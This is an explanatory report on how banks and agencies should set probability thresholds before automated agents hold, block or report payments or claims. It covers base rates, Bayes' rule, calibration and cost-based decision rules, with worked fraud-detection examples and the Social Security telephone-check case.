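# Setting action thresholds for agents that act on anomaly judgments

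## What separates a flag from an action

An action threshold is the probability of wrongdoing above which a given step against a person does less harm, on average, than the alternatives. Banks need such thresholds when their software stops payments, and welfare agencies need them when theirs stops benefits. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can look into a case and act on it without waiting for a person, now need them too. Such systems often start from anomaly detection, which *Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines as finding patterns in data "that do not conform to expected behavior". The output is a flag, or alert, which records that a case looks unusual. An action affects the person concerned, for example by delaying a payment or closing an account, while a flag by itself does not.

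### One unusual payment

Take a customer of a British bank whose account has shown the same salary, rent and groceries for three years. Late one Thursday the bank receives an order to send £4,800 from it to a payee she has never paid before. This may be the deposit for a new kitchen. It may be a thief with her password. Or she may be typing in the order herself while a caller pretends to be from the bank's fraud department. An agent watching the account can do any of the following:

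- Ignore it. The money goes out and no trace remains that anything looked odd.
- Record it. The money still goes out, but the flag is there if a second odd payment follows.
- Ask the customer. This is cheap, though it interrupts her, and her answer may be worth less than it seems (see below).
- Hold the payment. A hold is a time-limited pause that the bank lifts unless further evidence supports something stronger.
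- Block the payment, that is, refuse to carry it out at all.
- Close the account, which stops every later payment as well as this one.
- Report her, or the payee, to the authorities. Banks do this with a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a financial institution files when it suspects a crime.

The agent can also escalate, meaning that it passes the case to a person who then picks from the same list.

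Asking the customer is often the right first step, but the question has to be about the payee and the story behind the payment. "Did you make this payment?" catches a thief who has the customer's password but misses a caller who has tricked the customer into paying. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) attributes 71% of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, by number, to manipulation of the payer. In those cases the customer gave the order, believed it was legitimate, and would probably have confirmed it.

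British rules can treat neighbouring steps on the list very differently. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank may hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after receipt. It may use the time only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the receiving bank, to find out whether to pay. Once it establishes that it should pay, it must do so without waiting for the deadline.

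A hold does not relax the conditions under which the bank may refuse the payment. It also does not settle whether the bank must file a report, which the FCA treats as a distinct assessment under separate crime legislation. A bank that files a report may still be able to make the payment. If it suspects the funds are criminal, it can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against committing a money-laundering offence by handling them. Each step on the list therefore has its own test, rather than simply requiring a little more suspicion than the step before.

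The same guidance gives a practical way to tell when a flag has become an action, because the hold rules impose duties on a bank that delays a payment but not on one that merely notes that the payment looked odd. A bank that delays a payment must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless it comes to suspect the payer too or the law forbids telling her. It must cover any interest and late-payment charges that the delay causes her, even if the suspicion proves right. The FCA also expects the bank to record the grounds for the delay, its length and the outcome, and thinks the bank will probably need staff whom the customer can reach in real time.

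### Unusual is not the same as wrongful

An anomaly detector measures how far a case lies from what the system expects, not how likely the case is to be wrongful. That distance can be large when nothing wrongful has happened and small when something has.

Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, describe customers who practise "jam jarring", keeping one card for petrol and another for the supermarket, for example. When such a customer buys groceries with the petrol card, the purchase is a real anomaly but almost always legitimate. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) describes the reverse case. American banks must report every currency transaction over $10,000, suspicious or not, so launderers split large sums into smaller ones that can each look ordinary.

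Bolton and Hand distinguish two kinds of fraud detection. Unsupervised methods look for the accounts or customers most dissimilar from the norm, while supervised methods learn from past records labelled fraudulent or legitimate. A supervised score measures resemblance to earlier frauds, which is better evidence of fraud than unusualness alone. But supervised methods can find only the types of fraud that have happened before, and their labels contain errors, since a fraud that nobody noticed is recorded as a legitimate payment. Bolton and Hand treat the result of either method as a "suspicion score", a reason to investigate the case in more detail. They write that statistical analysis alone can seldom make anyone certain that a fraud has taken place.

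The FCA makes the same distinction: "A payment order which appears unusual is not necessarily suspicious." Even customers with stable habits make odd payments now and then, and many customers have erratic habits for good reasons. An unusual payment is a basis for further enquiry, but a hold requires reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Those grounds need an objective factual foundation, which is more than speculation and less than knowledge. The FCA attaches no percentage to that test. A human investigator can apply it without one, but a program that holds payments by comparing a score with a cut-off uses a specific number, whether or not anyone chose that number to reflect the test.

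People in the field often treat how unusual a case is as if it were how risky it is. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a case study of a bank's system for ranking money-laundering alerts, describes the system's output as a "risk score (unusualness)" from 1 to 100. An alert with a score of 80 may have only a 3% chance of being money laundering. To find out, the bank would have to check how earlier alerts with that score turned out and use the results to convert the score into a calibrated probability, so that one in ten of the cases given 10% turns out to be real. A score cut-off, which is the raw score at which a system flags or acts, is therefore different from an action threshold, which is a probability. A score can be compared with an action threshold only after this conversion.

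### A bank with a million payments a day

From here on, this report uses the example of a bank that handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of examined cases that are real instances of what is being looked for, is therefore 0.1%. Bolton and Hand use the same rate in their illustration.

The example's fraud rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million, is high for most payments. The EBA counted about 17.06 million fraudulent card payments in 2024 among some 111.05 billion, or 0.015%, roughly one in 6,500. The rate for remote card payments, which are mostly made online, was 0.068%, fairly close to the example. The rate for credit transfers was 0.002%, so a bank that handled only a million average credit transfers a day would see about 20 frauds instead of 1,000. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, a larger share of its flags would be false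 alarms at that bank than in the example.

The base rate also depends on which cases the system examines. Bolton and Hand quote researchers whose card database had a fraud rate of 0.2% before a conventional detection system filtered it and 0.1% afterwards. When an agent works behind another filter, its base rate is the rate among the cases that filter leaves.

Any detector sorts the day's payments into four groups. A true positive is a fraudulent payment that it flags, and a false positive is an innocent payment that it flags. A false negative is a fraud that it misses. A true negative is an innocent payment that it leaves alone. Suppose, purely to fix the definitions, that the detector flags 10,000 payments in a day and 500 of them are fraudulent:

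| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 500 (true positives) | 500 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 9,500 (false positives) | 989,500 (true negatives) | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates come out of this table, and the difference between them lies in what one divides by.

- Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags: 500 / 1,000 = 50%.
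- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real: 500 / 10,000 = 5%.
- The false-alert share is the share of flagged cases that prove innocent: 9,500 / 10,000 = 95%. It is always one minus precision.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags: 9,500 / 999,000 = 0.95%.

### What "95% false positives" means

The last two rates share a numerator and differ by a factor of a hundred, but the financial industry often calls both of them the "false positive rate". For example, *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on Columbia University's website, puts the false-positive rates of most transaction-monitoring systems at about 90% to 95%. This has to be a share of alerts. If it were a share of innocent payments, which is what the term means in statistics and medicine, a 95% rate in the example would mean flagging 949,050 innocent payments a day, and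 no bank could work that way. A paper on the website of Swift, the interbank messaging network, clearly uses the term for a share of alerts, because it lists its "false positive" rates beside the share of alerts that end in a report to the authorities, 2% to 10%.

Both meanings can appear in one document. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) build a model that re-scores the alerts a bank's rules have already produced. They report that fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts in their data were suspicious, "resulting in over 97% false positives", which is a false-alert share. They then tune the model to a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it still flags 20% of the innocent accounts in the alert pile.

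The share of alerts that are false falls from 97% to about 88%, not to 20%. Suppose 30 of 1,000 alerted accounts are suspicious and 970 are innocent. The model keeps 20% of the innocent accounts, which is 194, and at 90% recall it keeps 27 of the suspicious ones. That leaves 221 accounts to review instead of 1,000, which saves a lot of work, but 194 of them are innocent.

The false-alert share also doesn't measure how many innocent people a system affects. If the example bank flagged only 100 payments a day, five of them fraudulent, the false-alert share would still be 95%, but the detector would affect 95 innocent payers a day instead of 9,500 (and would miss 995 frauds out of 1,000). For an agent about to hold the £4,800, though, the false-alert share is much more relevant than the number of innocent payers affected. The agent already has a flagged payment, and its decision depends on how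 often payments like this one turn out to be legitimate.

### When the software takes the step itself

Whether the agent should hold that payment depends on three quantities. The first is the probability that the payment is fraudulent given everything the agent knows, which it can calculate from the base rate and the detector's error rates using Bayes' rule. The second is the harm done by each kind of error, letting a fraud through or stopping an innocent payment. The harm from a missed fraud can vary widely with the type of payment. According to the EBA figures, the average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76 and the average fraudulent credit transfer was €2,155, and customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers but 38% on cards. The third is reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo the step if it proves wrong, and how completely.

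Banks could long avoid putting numbers on these because the software produced a list and people decided what to do with it. As Bolton and Hand describe it, the bank ranks records by suspicion score and investigators concentrate on the top. Only the order of the list matters, so if every score doubled, investigators would still open the same cases in the same sequence. An agent deciding whether to hold a single payment can't rely on the order. It has to determine whether that payment's score is high enough to justify a hold, and for that it needs a calibrated probability.

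The analyst also added evidence. *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* (2021) describes the final human step in money-laundering work as recognising "suspicious" transactions among the "unusual" ones. A detector measures whether a transaction is unusual, but acting on it requires grounds for suspicion. If the software goes straight from score to hold, nobody makes that judgment. If an AI agent investigates first, the decision depends on how well it investigates. Banks are already giving agents part of this work. FNBO, an Omaha bank, says its agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts, according to *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026). Faster research is not necessarily accurate, however. In *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, Randall (2026) reported in December that the best of 14 AI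 models tested on anti-money-laundering investigations had a pass rate of 43%.

The action the software takes determines which errors it can make and who notices them. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* was testing a system that closes the lowest-scoring alerts without an investigator seeing them. This takes a decision away from people, but the customer notices nothing, and the main risk is missing a launderer. A dedicated team evaluates the closed alerts, so the bank can catch some of its mistakes. Software that holds the highest-scoring payments risks delaying a legitimate one, and the customer finds out before the bank does.

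If analysts review flags before any payment is held, the 9,500 false positives in the table waste analysts' time. If the same detector places holds automatically, they leave 9,500 innocent customers a day with money stuck in their accounts. The bank must notify each of them, and many will call. Analysts' limited speed also caps the harm, since a team that can open only 400 cases a day cannot wrongly hold more than 400 payments a day.

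## How base rates turn an anomaly score into a probability

Suppose the bank improves its detector until recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. On a day with 1,000 frauds among a million payments, it flags 900 of the frauds and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate payments. The detector classifies 99% of all payments correctly, but only 8.3% of the 10,890 payments it flags are fraudulent.

### Bayes' rule in odds

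Bayes' rule gives the same answer without any counting of payments. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The base rate is one fraudulent payment in 1,000, so the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in fraudulent payments than in innocent ones. For a flag, it is recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The posterior odds, which take the flag into account, are the prior odds times this ratio, or 90 to 999. The probability that a flagged payment is fraudulent is therefore 90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%.

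This form keeps the detector's quality (the likelihood ratio) apart from the population it works on (the prior odds). The same detector gives very different results on different populations:

| Base rate | Frauds per million payments | Frauds flagged | Innocent payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 18 | about 10,000 | 0.18% |

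The bottom row uses the European fraud rate for credit transfers. The £4,800 order is a credit transfer, so if the agent knew only that this detector had flagged it, 0.18% would be a better estimate than 8.3%.

In the running example, perfect recall would increase the likelihood ratio from 90 to 100, which raises precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. For precision to reach 50%, the likelihood ratio must be 999, enough to cancel the prior odds. At 90% recall, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, or 900 false alarms a day instead of 9,990.

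The 8.3% is also an average over all payments above the score cut-off. If the 1,000 highest-scoring payments contain 500 of the frauds, half of those payments are fraudulent, but only 400 of the other 9,890 flagged payments are, or 4%. An agent deciding about one payment should use the likelihood ratio for that payment's score rather than the ratio for all flagged payments. In this example, the ratio is 999 for the top 1,000 payments and about 42 for the other flagged payments.

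### How few false alarms a rare event allows

Computer security researchers met this problem early. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site whose few tens of workstations produce 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million, or 0.002%, the same as for credit transfers.

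Axelsson then asked how low the false-positive rate would have to be. At 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70%, precision would still be 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson groups the records by tens into 100,000 events, so that rate would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than to recognise intrusions.

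He compared this requirement with published test results. All the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while a few other systems came close to meeting the requirement. Those results are more than 25 years old, so they are poor evidence about current products. The requirement follows from arithmetic and applies to any detector that faces the same base rate.

Axelsson assumed the base rate, though. He calls his probabilities subjective and asks for measurements to replace them. He also admits that he skirted the question of what to count by declaring that ten records make one event. A bank also has to choose what to count. If a thief sends ten payments from one account, that is ten frauds if the bank counts payments and one if it counts accounts. Either unit works, as long as the bank uses the same one for the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate.

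### The Social Security telephone checks

In 2025 the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, began screening claims made by telephone. Aram Moghaddassi, an engineer with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had said on Fox News that 40% of calls to change direct-deposit details (the bank account that receives the benefit) came from fraudsters. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025), the agency's figure was that 40% of direct-deposit fraud was associated with phone calls. Moghaddassi had presented the share of frauds that involve a call as the share of calls that are fraudulent. Converting one into the other requires the base rate of fraud.

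The Social Security Administration (2025) began screening telephone claims on 14 April, using software that it said analysed "patterns and anomalies within a person's account". Anyone the software flagged would have to prove their identity in person. Before screening began, the agency said it might flag 70,000 of 4.5 million telephone claims a year, or 1.6% (The Signal, *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing*, 2025). Staff had to hold claims for up to three business days while the check ran, so the hold also applied to claimants whom the software did not flag.

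By mid-May the agency had checked over 110,000 claims and flagged fewer than 1% of them. Nextgov/FCW found that the agency rated only two as having a high probability of fraud and had confirmed neither. In an internal memo of 9 May (Social Security Administration, 2025), Stephen Evangelista, the deputy commissioner for operations, wrote that none of the flagged cases had so far turned out to have a high probability of fraud.

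The check found likely fraud at a rate of two in 110,000, which is 0.0018%, or one in 55,000. The true rate may be higher, since nobody knows the software's recall, and the announcement may have deterred some fraudsters from phoning. But even if the software missed nine frauds out of ten, the base rate would be only about one in 5,500.

Evangelista wrote that the three-day hold had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25%, with "no appreciable results in terms of actual fraud". If staff held all 110,000 claims for the full three days, claimants waited 330,000 business days, or 165,000 for each of the two suspected frauds. The hold was only one reason for the agency's growing backlog. AARP's *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone* reports that a union official called the hold a factor but blamed staff shortages more, while the agency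 pointed to a record number of people reaching retirement age.

Leland Dudek, a senior adviser at the SSA, responded to the Nextgov/FCW story by saying the agency had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days, counting all transactions involving direct deposit, by phone and online. A spokesperson later explained, in Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), that new tools had flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers where someone asked by phone to change direct-deposit details and failed a security measure. Up to 72% of the people flagged did not try again, which the agency took as a strong sign that many of the attempts were not legitimate. This is some evidence of fraud, but honest people who fail a security check also give up.

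Fraud is probably much more common among direct-deposit change requests than among claims. The SSA Office of the Inspector General estimated that unauthorised changes made through the agency's 800 number misdirected the benefits of about 1,197 people in the last three months of 2023. It counted 74,916 people with direct-deposit changes through that number in October 2024. If monthly volume was similar in late 2023, roughly 0.5% of changes were fraudulent. That is nearly 300 times the rate the agency found among telephone claims, but far below 40%.

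The agency dropped the hold on 17 May but kept screening every telephone claim. It also promised to flag only the claims with the highest probability of fraud. A higher cut-off spares some people a trip to an office, but it would not have shortened the wait, because the check itself caused the wait.

### Correcting for a different base rate

A model's output is a probability only for a population like the one it was trained on. If only the base rate changes, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds, which are the model's probability converted to odds, multiplied by the prior odds in the new population, and divided by the prior odds in the training data.

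Suppose a model was trained on payments of which 0.1% were fraudulent, and it gives a credit transfer a 30% chance of fraud, or odds of 0.43. The prior odds of fraud among credit transfers are about a fiftieth of those in the training data, so the model's odds must be divided by 50. The corrected odds are 0.0086, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

The correction assumes that frauds in the new population differ from the old ones only in how common they are. That is doubtful in this example, because most fraudulent credit transfers involve a manipulated payer, and a model trained on stolen card details has learned little about such frauds. Its likelihood ratios would be wrong as well as its prior, so the bank would need new labelled cases instead of a formula.

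Developers often change the base rate in the training data. Learning algorithms tend to do badly when one class is very rare. As Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi explain in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, a standard remedy is undersampling, which here means keeping every fraud but only a random fraction of the legitimate payments. Fraud is then far more common in the training data than in real payments, so the model's fraud probabilities are far too high.

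Dal Pozzolo and other researchers derived a correction from Bayes' rule in 2015, which Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) restate in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*. If β is the fraction of legitimate cases that the developers kept and s is the model's output, the corrected probability is:

p = βs / (1 − s + βs)

In odds, this just multiplies the model's output by β. Suppose the bank trains on one day's 1,000 frauds and a random 1,000 of the 999,000 innocent payments, so that β is 1/999. Then:

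- An output of 50% corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, which is the base rate. The model has found nothing suspicious about the payment.
- An output of 90% corresponds to 0.9%.
- An output of 99% corresponds to 9%.
- Only an output of 99.9% corresponds to 50%.

Correcting for the base rate doesn't change the order of the scores, so investigators who work down a ranked list may never notice if the correction is missing. But without it, an agent told to hold any payment scored above 50% would start holding payments that are no more suspicious than average.

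### Two alerts about one payment

When fraud is rare, one flag is weak evidence, so it seems natural to wait for another. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes waiting-time policies for intrusion alarms, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless. How much evidence a further alert adds depends on how it relates to the previous one.

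Suppose the bank buys a second detector, also with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and both flag the £4,800 payment. If the detectors err independently, the agent can multiply their likelihood ratios to get 90 × 90 = 8,100. At the base rate of 0.1%, this raises the probability of fraud from 8.3% with one flag to 89% with both.

Independence here means that, among innocent payments, a flag from the old detector does not make a flag from the new one any more likely, and that the same holds among frauds. That is rarely true of payment alerts. For example, a deposit for a new kitchen goes to a new payee and is also unusually large, so an innocent customer who sets off an alert about the payee is quite likely to set off one about the amount.

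The new detector's likelihood ratio should be calculated among payments that the old detector has already flagged. Suppose the new detector flags 95% of the 900 frauds in that group and 60% of the 9,990 innocent payments. Its ratio is then 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, instead of 90. Both detectors have flagged 855 frauds and 5,994 innocent payments, so the probability that a payment with both flags is fraudulent is 12.5%. An agent that multiplied the ratios as if the alerts were independent would calculate 89%. If the new detector merely repeats the old one, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 8.3%, however many times the alert appears.

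Software that uses naive Bayes, a common classification method, makes the same mistake by multiplying likelihood ratios as though every piece of evidence were independent. *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) lists naive Bayes among the classifiers whose scores are heavily skewed.

Signals can also be stronger evidence in combination than their separate strengths suggest. In INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), Govind Nair points out that a normally weak red flag for money laundering can become highly relevant when there is negative news about the customer. He recommends modelling how the signals interact, which would cover both problems. A bank with enough history could more simply treat the two alerts occurring together as a single piece of evidence, and count how often that happened in past frauds and in past innocent payments.

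### Checking calibration

All these errors show up in the same test. The bank takes past cases with known outcomes that the model was not trained on and groups them by the probability the model gave. In each group, it compares the average predicted probability with the share of cases that proved real. Wheeler ran this check in *Adjusting predicted probabilities for sampling* on a model trained on undersampled data. In the top group, the average predicted probability was 80%, but the event happened in only 20% of cases. A probability that a language model states in words needs the same check.

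Checking low probabilities takes a lot of data. Among 100 payments that the model gives a 1% probability of fraud, the bank should expect one fraud, but it has a 37% chance of seeing none even if the model is exactly right. With 10,000 such payments it should expect about 100 frauds, give or take 20, which is enough to tell 1% from 2%. The bank also has to learn which payments were fraudulent, which is difficult for payments it blocked.

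If the check fails, the bank can fit a second, simpler model that converts the outputs into probabilities. Phelps and colleagues compare several ways to do this after undersampling. The formula with β is exact only if the original model fits its own training data perfectly, and it leaves any other error in place. Platt's scaling, a popular alternative, fits an S-shaped curve from the model's output to the observed outcomes. Phelps and colleagues prove that it cannot correct a model whose only fault is the undersampling, although it can work for one that also pushes its estimates towards 50% in a particular way. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases and can follow almost any pattern of error, but Kull and colleagues warn that it overfits small datasets. Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a flexible smooth curve to the log-odds of the output (the logarithm of the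 odds), unless there is good reason to think that Platt's scaling would have suited the model had it been trained without undersampling.

A model can pass the calibration test without being useful. In the running example, a model that gives every payment a 0.1% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help in choosing which payments to hold.

A model's probabilities can also be right on average but wrong for a particular kind of payment. Suppose it gives 1,000 payments a 10% chance of fraud, and 100 of them prove fraudulent. If 900 were card payments, with 99 frauds, and 100 were credit transfers, with one, the true rates were 11% and 1%. Nair advises banks to divide customers into homogeneous groups and estimate the prior for each. The calibration check needs the same division. Without it, the overall figures will look fine even though an agent that holds every payment scored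 above 5% will hold all 100 transfers to stop one fraud.

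## How the costs of error set the threshold

Suppose the agent has a calibrated probability p that a payment is fraudulent, and can only block the payment or let it through. (A hold that the bank can lift later adds a third option and a second threshold; see below.) Blocking an innocent payment costs C, which covers the customer's trouble and the staff time needed to fix the mistake. Letting a fraudulent payment through costs L. For now, assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

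Blocking is a mistake only if the payment is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Letting the payment through is a mistake only if it is fraudulent, so its expected cost is pL. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than pL, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Let C be £20 and let L be the full amount of the payment, assuming stolen money is never recovered. The threshold is then 20 / 2,020 = 1.0% for a £2,000 payment and 20 / 70 = 28.6% for a £50 payment. If both have a 5% chance of being fraudulent, the agent should block the larger payment and allow the smaller one.

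For the £4,800 order, the threshold is 0.41%. If the agent knows only that the detector flagged a credit transfer, the chance of fraud is 0.18% and the payment should go through. If the chance is 8.3%, the agent should block the payment, even though it is 11 times as likely to be legitimate as fraudulent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the same example of a large card payment that a bank can rationally refuse while believing it is legitimate. Many standard algorithms use a default cut-off of 50%, which is right only if the two errors cost the same.

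Expressed in odds, the rule is to block a payment when the odds of fraud, p / (1 − p), are greater than C / L, so only the ratio of the two costs matters. At the threshold, the bank blocks L / C innocent payments for each fraud it stops, which is 100 for payments of £2,000 and 2.5 for payments of £50.

### Four costs instead of two

Correct decisions have consequences too. The bank may earn a fee on a legitimate payment, and it may spend staff time on a fraud it has stopped. Elkan's general form therefore has four costs, with gains entered as negative costs:

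| | Innocent payment | Fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Block | w | y |
| Let through | x | z |

threshold = (w − x) / ((w − x) + (z − y))

Here w − x is the extra cost of blocking an innocent payment instead of letting it through, and z − y is the extra cost of letting a fraud through instead of blocking it. These differences are the C and L of the simpler rule.

In Elkan's card example, the bank earns 2% on each legitimate payment it approves. Adding this fee to the £20 example triples the threshold for a £2,000 payment, because a wrongful block now also costs the bank £40 in lost income. With the fee, the threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the bank has to investigate and contact the customer whenever it stops a payment,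 so the cost is the same whether or not the payment is fraudulent. The threshold is then that cost divided by the payment amount.

| Payment | Simple rule, C = £20 | With a 2% fee | With £20 spent on every block |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 28.6% | 29.6% | 40% |
| £2,000 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| £4,800 | 0.41% | 2.4% | 0.42% |

It is easy to count the same amount twice in a table of four costs. If the bank enters the £40 fee both as a gain from approving a legitimate payment and as a loss from refusing one, the threshold for a £2,000 payment comes out at 4.8% instead of 2.9%. Elkan advises recording every outcome as a gain or loss relative to the position before the decision. A public dataset of German loan applicants breaks this rule. Its cost table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good applicant and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. The table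 happens to give the right threshold, one in six, but totals calculated from it are wrong.

### Where the base rate comes in

The formula doesn't include the base rate, but a calibrated p already reflects it. Raising the threshold when fraud is rarer, in order to limit false alarms, would therefore count the rarity of fraud twice. A 1% chance of losing £2,000 is equally bad whether fraud is common or rare in the population.

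The base rate changes how strong the evidence must be for a payment to reach the threshold. For a £2,000 payment, the likelihood ratio must be about 10 if the base rate is 0.1%, and about 500 if it is 0.002%. A flag from the example detector has a likelihood ratio of 90, so it justifies a block at the 0.1% base rate but not at 0.002%. If the base rate were 1%, an average £2,000 payment would be at the threshold without any further evidence.

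The score cut-off moves the same way. Suppose the bank trained its model on equal numbers of fraudulent and innocent payments, as in the undersampling example above. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 1.0% threshold corresponds to a raw output of 91%. If the base rate drops to 0.002%, the cut-off has to rise to 99.8%, while the threshold stays at 1.0%.

Some developers try to build the threshold into the training data instead. Elkan proves that if they keep only one innocent case in 100, an algorithm with a 50% cut-off will behave as if it had a 1% threshold. But Elkan also argues that this rebalancing has little effect on the models that common learning methods produce, and recommends training on the unaltered data and working out the decision afterwards. This also lets each payment have its own threshold.

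### Large payments

The threshold falls as the amount rises only because C stays at £20 while L grows. A fixed C is reasonable for the bank's phone calls but less so for the harm to the customer, who may need a second trip to a shop if a £50 payment is blocked but could lose a house purchase if the payment is £85,000. If C were always 1% of the amount, the threshold would be 1.0% for every payment.

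With C fixed at £20, the threshold for the £85,000 payment is 0.02%, which would justify blocking it on very weak evidence. A bank that uses amount-based thresholds should therefore check its estimate of C, especially for large payments. Höppner and colleagues note that their method also works with a cost that varies with the friction the customer experiences.

### What cost-based decisions saved in tests

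In 2013, Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues tried the idea on real payments from a large European card processor in *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*. "Bayes minimum risk" means choosing the action with the lower expected cost. The researchers trained their models on payments from January to October 2012 and tested them on 125,000 payments from November and December, 600 of them fraudulent. With no detection, those frauds would have cost €148,562. The researchers set the cost of investigating a payment at €2.50 and the cost of missing a fraud at the full amount of the payment.

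Their best ordinary model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With the default 50% cut-off, it reduced the total cost to €47,669. Giving each payment its own threshold reduced the cost by a further 23%, to €36,634, but only after the researchers had corrected the probabilities for undersampling. Without the correction, the total was €58,165, worse than with the default cut-off. The researchers also tried a single cut-off tuned to minimise cost. The corrected per-payment thresholds had almost 25% lower recall than this cut-off but lost less money, because they concentrated on large frauds.

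Höppner and colleagues went further and trained models to minimise expected cost directly. They used 284,807 European card payments from 2013, 492 of them fraudulent, and 31,763 transactions from a large bank, 506 of them fraudulent. On the bank's data, the new training method saved an average of €0.62 per transaction with logistic regression and €3.25 with boosted trees. All the models compared used amount-based thresholds, so these savings come from the training rather than the thresholds. The cost-trained logistic regression saved the most money on the bank's data but had the worst F1 score (a common measure that averages precision and recall), so a bank that chose its model by F1 would have rejected it.

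The detectors in both studies are dated, but the comparisons of decision rules are still of some interest. More recent work on the 2013 card data shows how much the value of C matters. *Enhancing Credit Card Fraud Detection under Severe Class Imbalance using Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Vu, 2026) compared cut-offs for one model on a test set with 98 frauds. Each cut-off applied to all payments, and Vu did not calibrate the scores. Each false alarm cost €1, and each missed fraud cost the amount of the payment.

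| Cut-off chosen to | Score cut-off | False alarms | Missed frauds | Simulated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise F1 | 0.58 | 13 | 16 | €1,970 |
| Minimise cost | 0.004 | 363 | 9 | €1,657 |

At €1 per false alarm, the lower cut-off catches seven more frauds, adds 350 false alarms and saves 16%. Those frauds were worth about €663, so the lower cut-off is cheaper only if a false alarm costs less than €1.89. At €20 per false alarm, it would cost nearly four times as much as the higher one. Vu calls the €1 figure illustrative and warns against treating the result as a recommendation. The cost-minimising cut-off is also unstable: it was 18 times as high, at 0.072, when Vu divided the data by time instead of at random.

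Setting a separate threshold for each payment may earn little more than using one good cut-off. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial that uses the same card data, sets thresholds from about 33% for the smallest payments to 2% for the largest. Approving every payment in the test set would have earned the card operator €216,525. A single cut-off of 3%, tuned on the other half of the data, earned €238,123. Separate thresholds earned €237,032, or €238,588 after an extra calibration step. With 246 frauds in the test set, such small differences could be due to chance. The two methods treat a payment differently only when its fraud probability lies between the single cut-off and the payment's own threshold, and a good detector probably puts few payments in that range.

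### Whose costs count

So far C and L have included everyone's costs. A bank that sets its own threshold may count only what it pays itself. Suppose that a wrongful block costs the bank £5 in staff time and the customer £15 in trouble. The bank's threshold for a £2,000 payment then depends on how much of the fraud loss it has to bear:

| Share of fraud losses the bank bears | Bank's loss from a £2,000 fraud | Bank's threshold |
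|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | none (it never blocks) |
| 15% | £300 | 1.6% |
| 25% | £500 | 1.0% |
| 50% | £1,000 | 0.5% |
| 100% | £2,000 | 0.25% |

The threshold is 1.0% when everyone's costs are counted. A bank that bears all the fraud losses but ignores the trouble that wrongful blocks cause its customers will block far too readily. At a 0.5% chance of fraud, for example, a block does £19.90 of expected harm to prevent an expected loss of £10. If wrongful blocks cost the bank nothing, its cheapest policy is to block everything.

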